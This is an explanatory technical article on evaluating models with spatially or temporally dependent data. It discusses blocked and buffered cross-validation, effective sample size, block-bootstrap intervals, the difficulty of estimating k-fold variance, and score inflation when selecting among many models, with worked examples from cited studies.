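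The second simulation used 50 species related by a family tree, with correlated errors between close relatives. The gap was a distance on the tree, and errors were correlated up to a distance of about 0.5 units. Random cross-validation usually chose models that were too complex and found the right form in fewer than a fifth of the simulations. Blocks and buffers did much better. But a buffer of 1.0, twice the range of the correlation, and blocked cross-validation with only five folds both overestimated the true error.

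The case study predicted where Douglas firs grow in western North America. Residual autocorrelation was almost zero beyond 220 km, yet the model's accuracy kept falling as the distance between training and test data grew to 1,500 km. Unfamiliar climates explained only part of this decline. Roberts and colleagues suspect that the relationship between trees and climate also differs between regions, for example because of competitors, diseases or local adaptation. If so, the low scores at long distances correctly estimate how well the model would predict a new region, but underestimate how well it would fill in the existing map.

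They suggest keeping blocks no larger than necessary and spreading similar conditions over all the folds. For a time series, each fold could consist of several short blocks from different seasons. Every block needs its own gap, so using more blocks leaves less training data. With ten folds in the long series above, testing four separate blocks of 25 points per fold instead of one block of 100 increases the number of points deleted per fold from 30 to 120 and reduces the training set from 870 points to 780.

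### The objection that blocking overstates error

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) go further and reject blocking altogether for judging maps. They treated an existing map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 points from it, trained a random forest to predict biomass from 28 environmental variables, and compared the cross-validated error with the real error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the points.

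When the points were spread evenly or at random over the map, random cross-validation was almost unbiased. Both spatial methods overestimated the error, and testing on single points with a buffer overestimated it most. When the points were clustered, random cross-validation underestimated the error, because each test point had close neighbours in the training set, which most of the map lacked.

The buffer had a radius of 350 km, slightly more than the range of the autocorrelation, in an area of 928 by 1,642 km. A buffer that size around a central test point removes a quarter of the area, including the places most similar to the test point. Almost every place on the finished map is closer than that to a sample, so the test was much harder than the actual mapping task.

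Wadoux and colleagues argue that spatial cross-validation tries both to keep test points away from training data and to avoid extrapolation, and that these aims conflict. They recommend checking the map against a new random sample of places. The same approach works for filling in missing days in a sensor record if someone can measure a random selection of those days, but it doesn't work for forecasting because future days can't be measured yet.

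Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment in May 2026 and added two cases, one with moderately uneven sampling and one in which the model had to predict a separate region. They propose that folds should put test points about as far from the training data as the places the model will have to predict, rather than aim for independence. A method that matches these distances gave reliable estimates in every case except the separate region, where even the blocked and matched scores were too optimistic because the new region contained conditions that no fold could reproduce.

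Matching the distance to the task also works in time. Suppose a shop retrains its sales model on the first of each month and uses it until the next, so it forecasts 1 to 31 days past the end of the training data. Walk-forward validation with one-month blocks reproduces those distances, whereas adding a 60-day gap before each block would make the test harder than the real task. The shop never has later data to train on, so the matching distance after each test block is infinite. Purged k-fold can only approximate that with an embargo, and does so well only if the series' dependence on its past fades quickly and the series does not drift.

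## How uncertain the resulting score is

Even with a good gap between the training and test data, the test points within a block are close together in time. If a solar forecast is wrong at nine o'clock because of fog, it will probably be wrong at ten too, and the second error adds little information about the model. This dependence doesn't bias the average test error, but it makes the average less certain than it would be with the same number of independent test points.

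Let e_1, …, e_n be the errors on n test points, each with variance σ², and let ρ(d) be the correlation between errors d steps apart. The variance of their average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{d=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{d}{n}\Big)\rho(d)\right].$$

Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, found this formula in papers going back to 1935. When the errors are independent, the bracket equals 1. Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent errors that would give an equally precise average.

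If consecutive errors have correlation a, and the correlation is multiplied by a with each further step, the bracket is close to (1 + a)/(1 − a) in a long series. With a = 0.9 it is 1.9/0.1 = 19, so 1,000 test points count as about 53 independent ones.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of those 1,000 points. If its mistakes are independent, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. With an autocorrelation of 0.9 between successive results, the standard error rises to 5.5 points and the interval runs from 69% to 91%.

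The score's uncertainty depends on the autocorrelation of the numbers the analyst averages, which can differ from that of the series or the raw forecast errors. If normally distributed forecast errors have an autocorrelation of 0.9, their squares have an autocorrelation of 0.81, and the variance of the mean squared error is 9.5 times what it would be with independent errors, instead of 19 times. A one-step forecaster that uses enough lags may have almost independent errors even if the series is strongly autocorrelated.

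Recording more often over the same period doesn't reduce the uncertainty much. Zięba considers a 286-second recording of a signal whose autocorrelation decays with a time constant of 239 milliseconds. By Zięba's formula, 100 readings are equivalent to 100 independent ones, 1,000 to 536, and 10,000 to 598, which is the limit for any number of readings.

### An audit of overlapping test windows

*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, September 2026) measured the effect in activity recognition. It used phone data from 51 people (WISDM) and thigh-sensor data from 22 people during their normal lives (HARTH). On each dataset, it compared a random forest with MiniROCKET, a fast method for extracting features from time series. No person was in both the training and test sets, so the usual leakage was absent.

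They separate three questions that a single accuracy figure leaves mixed up:

- To find out which model is better on these recordings, they average over all windows and allow for correlation between neighbouring windows.
- To find out which is better on new recordings of the same people, they give each recording equal weight and allow for correlation between recordings of one person.
- To find out which is better for new people, they compute one difference per person and treat the people as the independent units.

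For the first question, they use a standard correction that estimates the autocorrelation from the test results. It adds up the products of pairs of results up to K steps apart, with weights that fall steadily to zero. At 75% overlap, each window shares readings with the next three, and they set K to at least six.

Shi and colleagues first simulated pairs of equally accurate models. For such pairs, a sound test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of cases.

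| Simulated question | Windows treated as independent | Corrected for neighbouring windows | One difference per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| These recordings, no overlap | 5.4% | 5.9% | – |
| These recordings, 50% overlap | 8.5% | 5.5% | – |
| These recordings, 75% overlap | 16.9% | 7.2% | – |
| New people | 72.4% | 66.2% | 5.5% |

The last row matters most. Correcting for time hardly helps if the models' relative performance varies from person to person, because thousands of windows from one person still show only how the models perform on that person.

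On the real data, increasing the overlap from zero to 75% almost quadrupled the number of test windows, but reduced the variance only as much as 1.75 to 1.94 times as many windows would have. The next table gives the width, in percentage points, of the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between the two models, for ten-second windows with 75% overlap.

| Question and method | WISDM | HARTH |
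|---|---|---|
| These recordings, windows treated as independent | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| These recordings, corrected | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| New recordings | 5.13 | 7.24 |
| New people | 4.86 | 9.24 |

Across these two settings and a third with five-second windows, the ordinary intervals for the existing recordings were too narrow by a factor of 1.22 to 1.66. For new people, the right interval on HARTH is almost 18 times as wide as the ordinary one. On WISDM, MiniROCKET leads by more than nine points, so the conclusion still holds. On HARTH, the estimated difference for new people is 0.07 points, and the interval includes advantages of more than four points in either direction.

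Shi and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which of the three questions they are asking before they compute anything. They should then report the number of independent units (recordings or people), the window length and step, how they computed the interval, and how much information the overlap added. If the product is for new people, the analysis by person should come first.

This advice can leave a small study with little to report. When Shi and colleagues simulated data with variation between people, the test by person detected a true difference of two points only 14% of the time, so an interval that includes zero is not evidence that two models are equally good. They caution that 22 people is a small sample for such methods, and that their intervals treat the trained models as fixed.

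### Why the spread across folds is a poor error bar

As a shortcut, many papers compute the interval from how much the scores differ between folds. *When Prices Double in a Week* (2026), which forecasts vegetable prices, averages R² over five walk-forward rounds, then adds and subtracts a multiple of s/√5, where s is the standard deviation of the five scores. It caps the upper limit at 1, the highest possible R².

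The formula treats the five scores as independent measurements of the same quantity. But later rounds of walk-forward validation train on more data, so part of the spread comes from the models improving. The scores also aren't independent, because the folds share training data. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no estimator of the variance of a k-fold score is unbiased for every data distribution, even when the observations are independent.

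Suppose each of the k folds tests m of the n observations. Let σ² be the variance of a single test error, ω the covariance of two errors in the same fold and γ the covariance of two errors in different folds. Errors within a fold are related because they come from the same model. Errors in different folds are related because the models share training data, and because each test block is part of the other folds' training sets. The variance of the cross-validation score is then

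$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{CV})=\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2+\frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega+\frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma .$$

The squared standard error computed from the spread of the fold scores is s²/k. On average it is too small by exactly γ, because anything that raises or lowers all the fold scores together leaves their spread unchanged.

No other formula gives an unbiased estimate of this variance for all kinds of data. Bengio and Grandvalet show that such an estimate would have to be a weighted sum of products of two errors. There are three kinds of product (an error with itself, with another in its fold, and with one in another fold), and their expected values are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the average error. To match the variance above, the total weights on the three kinds must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These add up to 1, so the estimate's expected value also includes μ². Removing μ² would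 require weights that add up to 0, so no choice of weights works. Repeating cross-validation with new random splits doesn't help either, because the new scores come from the same n observations.

In experiments with linear regression and 10 folds, γ, the covariance between errors in different folds, contributed a lot to the variance in small samples. In data with outliers, it contributed about as much as σ², the variance of a single error, even with 20 observations per coefficient. When data are ordered in time, slowly changing conditions also correlate the errors of neighbouring folds, while drift can make the fold scores differ more. The spread of the fold scores may then be too small or too large to reflect the uncertainty of the overall score.

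According to *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025), it is still unclear how to estimate the variance consistently without additional data. It is easier to estimate how well the models already fitted would perform on average on more data like the test data. Most intervals for dependent test errors are for this average performance and leave out the variation that would come from new training data.

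### Intervals from blocks of test errors

The moving-block bootstrap is the most common method. The analyst:

1. puts the n test errors in time order;
2. draws random stretches of L consecutive errors, with replacement, until they add up to n;
3. averages the errors in this artificial series;
4. repeats this a few thousand times and uses the spread of the averages as the standard error.

The errors keep their real order inside each stretch, so the artificial series reproduces dependence over distances well below L. To compare two models, the analyst draws the same stretches for both, so that a hard period counts equally in both scores.

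Resampling should come after testing, because resampling the raw data first can put copies of the same observation on both sides of the split. This happened in *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) when a block bootstrap was applied before a cross-fitted analysis, which, like cross-validation, fits on one part of the data and evaluates on another. Some of the resulting intervals did not even contain their own estimate. The paper instead used a jackknife, which repeats the whole analysis with one block deleted at a time and so never duplicates an observation. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in 93.7% of simulations.

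When dependence is strong, block methods are better than ignoring it but still too optimistic. In *tsbootstrap*, a description of a software library, Gilda (2026) tested 90% intervals for the mean of 5,000 simulated series of each kind. The table gives the share of intervals that contained the true mean. The sieve method fits an autoregressive model and simulates new series from it.

| Series | Ordinary bootstrap | Moving blocks | Sieve |
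|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values, n = 200 | 89.6% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| Autocorrelation 0.9, n = 200 | 27.8% | 69.7% | 83.1% |
| Autocorrelation 0.5 with volatility clustering, n = 500 | 65.1% | 85.2% | 89.1% |
| Long memory, n = 1,000 | 8.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% |

The 27.8% is about what the variance formula implies for an interval more than four times too narrow. The 200 values in that row are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, too few for any of the methods to estimate the variance well. In the last row, the autocorrelation fades so slowly that all the methods fail.

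Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, apply the block bootstrap to the percentage by which one forecasting method beats another. In their example with US growth, inflation and interest rates, allowing for dependence roughly doubled the width of the intervals. They also correct for making many comparisons at once. When two methods are compared at 12 forecast horizons, the simplest correction (Bonferroni's) extends 90% intervals from 1.64 to 2.64 standard errors either side of the estimate. This correction is usually a little too cautious, and they recommend it for time series because the extra caution partly offsets standard errors that are too small.

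Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, deal with prediction intervals whose width comes from a model's past errors. They ask whether 90% intervals for electricity demand that contain only 85% of the later values are faulty or just unlucky. If n past errors set the width and the test has m points, the standard error of the share is

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}},$$

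where s² is the variance of a single hit or miss multiplied by the bracket from the variance formula. With n = m = 1,000 and independent hits, the shortfall of five points is 3.7 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a fault. If dependence multiplies the variance by 19, it is less than one standard error. Zhai and colleagues estimate s from the averages of separate blocks. They show that with very long memory the share doesn't even follow a normal distribution, and a different block method is needed.

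Walk-forward validation allows another kind of interval. If outcomes become known immediately, the difference between each test error and its expected value, given everything known beforehand, averages zero whatever happened earlier. Li points out that a family of existing methods therefore applies, some of which stay valid however often the analyst checks the score. These methods estimate the average expected error under the conditions that actually occurred, so their intervals don't account for the chance that the test year was unusually easy. *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (2026) extends intervals that allow repeated checking to serially dependent data more generally, which would suit a forecaster who updates a live score every week.

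### How long the blocks should be

The block length L in the block bootstrap is a compromise, because short blocks separate errors that depend on each other and long blocks leave too few separate periods to compare. The table shows this tradeoff for 1,000 test errors with an autocorrelation of 0.9, where the analyst estimates the standard error from the averages of separate blocks. The third column gives the square root of the expected variance estimate, relative to the true standard error. The last column gives the typical random error of the estimated standard error.

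| Block length | Blocks | Estimated standard error, share of the true one | Random error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 47% | ±5% |
| 20 | 50 | 75% | ±10% |
| 50 | 20 | 88% | ±16% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% | ±24% |
| 200 | 5 | 87% | ±35% |

Even the best choice is about 10% too low. With few blocks, Zhai and colleagues use a larger multiplier based on Student's t distribution. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is 2.38 with ten blocks and 3.10 with five, instead of the usual 1.96.

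*Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) sets the block length to the fourth root of the number of errors, which gives 5 for 1,000 errors. That length may be adequate for weak dependence, but here it would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. Gilda's library instead sets the block length automatically from the estimated autocorrelation.

A block bootstrap can also give a narrower interval than the ordinary one. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) has 36 monthly scores with an autocorrelation of −0.14. The ordinary interval for their average is −0.023 to 0.282, while the interval from six-month blocks is 0.039 to 0.228, which excludes zero. Negative autocorrelation makes an average more precise, but −0.14 would narrow the interval by only about 13% if the autocorrelation decayed geometrically, and the block interval is 38% narrower. The data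 contain only six separate six-month blocks, so much of the difference may be chance. The paper also treats the result with caution.

Some tests cover several series, which adds another level of dependence. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) has 36 test periods, four from each of nine series. Its main test uses only the nine series averages, much as Shi and colleagues use one difference per person.

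The test blocks of the cross-validation involve a similar compromise, but this one also affects how much training data remains. Suppose one fold tests 100 of 1,000 observations, the test errors have an autocorrelation of 0.9, and each test block requires deleting 30 training observations, as in the earlier example.

| Test blocks in the fold | Length of each | Effective sample size | Training set |
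|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 870 |
| 4 | 25 | 8 | 780 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 600 |
| 20 | 5 | 23 | 300 |

Spreading the test points over the series makes them more informative, but the extra gaps leave less data for training. The benefit is also limited to the individual fold, because under any of these designs the ten folds together test all 1,000 points, which carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. Short blocks therefore make sense when a single test set has to represent the whole period, but they do little to reduce the uncertainty of the overall k-fold score.

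### Periods that no test covers

Effective sample size measures uncertainty about conditions like those in the test data. It can't account for conditions that never occurred there. Li illustrates this with two possible histories that produce the same test errors. Suppose that in one of them the model's error is 10 points higher during the 20% of the record that was never tested. The average errors over the whole record then differ by two points, and an estimate based on the test errors must be off by at least one point in one of the histories. More generally, if the untested share is 1 − β and the hidden difference is Δ, the worst-case error is at least

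$$\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{2}.$$

This holds only if the hidden difference leaves the test errors unchanged. If the model trains on the untested period, unusual conditions in that period will usually change the model and its test errors. The bound therefore applies most clearly to data used for neither training nor testing, such as a gap.

Testing more of the record reduces this risk and the variance, but in a design that trains only on the past it leaves less data for training. Li combines the two effects into a lower limit on the mean squared error of the score, for stationary series and equal test blocks:

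$$\Big[L\big((1-\tfrac{\beta}{2})T\big)-L(T)\Big]^2+\frac{c\,\sigma_\infty^2}{\beta T}.$$

L(n) is the model's expected error after training on n observations, σ²_∞ is the bracketed factor in the variance formula times the variance of a test error, and c is a positive constant. As β increases, the first term, the squared bias from small training sets, grows and the second term, the variance, shrinks, and no value of β removes both.

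For example, take a linear regression with 20 coefficients, 1,000 observations, a noise variance of 1 and independent test errors. Walk-forward validation with many short test blocks gives approximately:

| Share tested (β) | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| 80% | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| 90% | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.057 |

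Testing on 80% of the series is the best of these choices, although the usual advice is to hold out a small final portion. If dependence multiplied the variance by 19 and left the bias unchanged, testing on 90% would be even better. A more complex model would favor a smaller test portion. Purged k-fold cross-validation avoids this tradeoff between bias and variance by also training on data that comes after the test period.

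In Li's simulation on random returns, the standard errors roughly match a variance proportional to 1/β, where β is the fraction of the series used for testing. Purged 5-fold, which tests on the whole series, had a standard error of 0.012. Scaling from that value predicts 0.017 for walk-forward over half the series and 0.027 for a test on the last fifth. The actual values were 0.015 and 0.028.

### The best of many models

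An uncertain score does more damage when an analyst uses it to choose. Suppose N models are equally good and their scores have a standard error of ς. The best score will be too high, because the winner is the model with the most luck. Li gives the inflation as up to about

$$\varsigma\,\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The table compares this limit with the average inflation for independent, normally distributed scores. The last two columns use the standard error of 5.5 points from the classifier example.

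| Models tried (N) | Limit, in standard errors | Average, in standard errors | Average, in points | Average if scores correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 17.9 | 5.7 |

The last column is usually more realistic. All models are tested on the same data, so a hard month lowers all their scores together without affecting which one is chosen. Only luck that differs between models inflates the chosen model's score. If the models' scores have a correlation of r with each other, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r).

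An analyst who treats the 1,000 test points as independent would assume a standard error of 1.3 points and subtract less than a quarter of the necessary correction. N also has to include the models the analyst tried and abandoned. Li adds that any leakage makes the problem worse, because the search tends to select the model that benefits most from the leak.

The safeguard is nested validation:

1. Set aside a final stretch of the series, with a gap before it.
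2. Choose the model, inputs and settings by cross-validation on the earlier data.
3. Train the chosen model on all the earlier data.
4. Test it once on the final stretch and report that score.

The luck that helped the winning model in step 2 doesn't carry over to the final stretch if the gap is wide enough. But if the analyst dislikes the result, changes the model and tests again, the final stretch becomes part of the search. Li cites a method by Dwork and colleagues (2015) that allows repeated use by releasing only answers with noise added.

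The search does not bias a single final test, but the resulting score is imprecise. If the test covers the last 200 of the 1,000 data points in the classifier example, they count as only about 11 independent points, and the standard error is 12 percentage points. Such a test can expose a model that only appeared to work, but it can't distinguish a good model from a slightly better one. Walk-forward validation that repeats the whole search before every test block gives more test data without reusing any of it for selection. Its score then measures the search procedure, which may pick a different model each time, rather than the analyst's final model.
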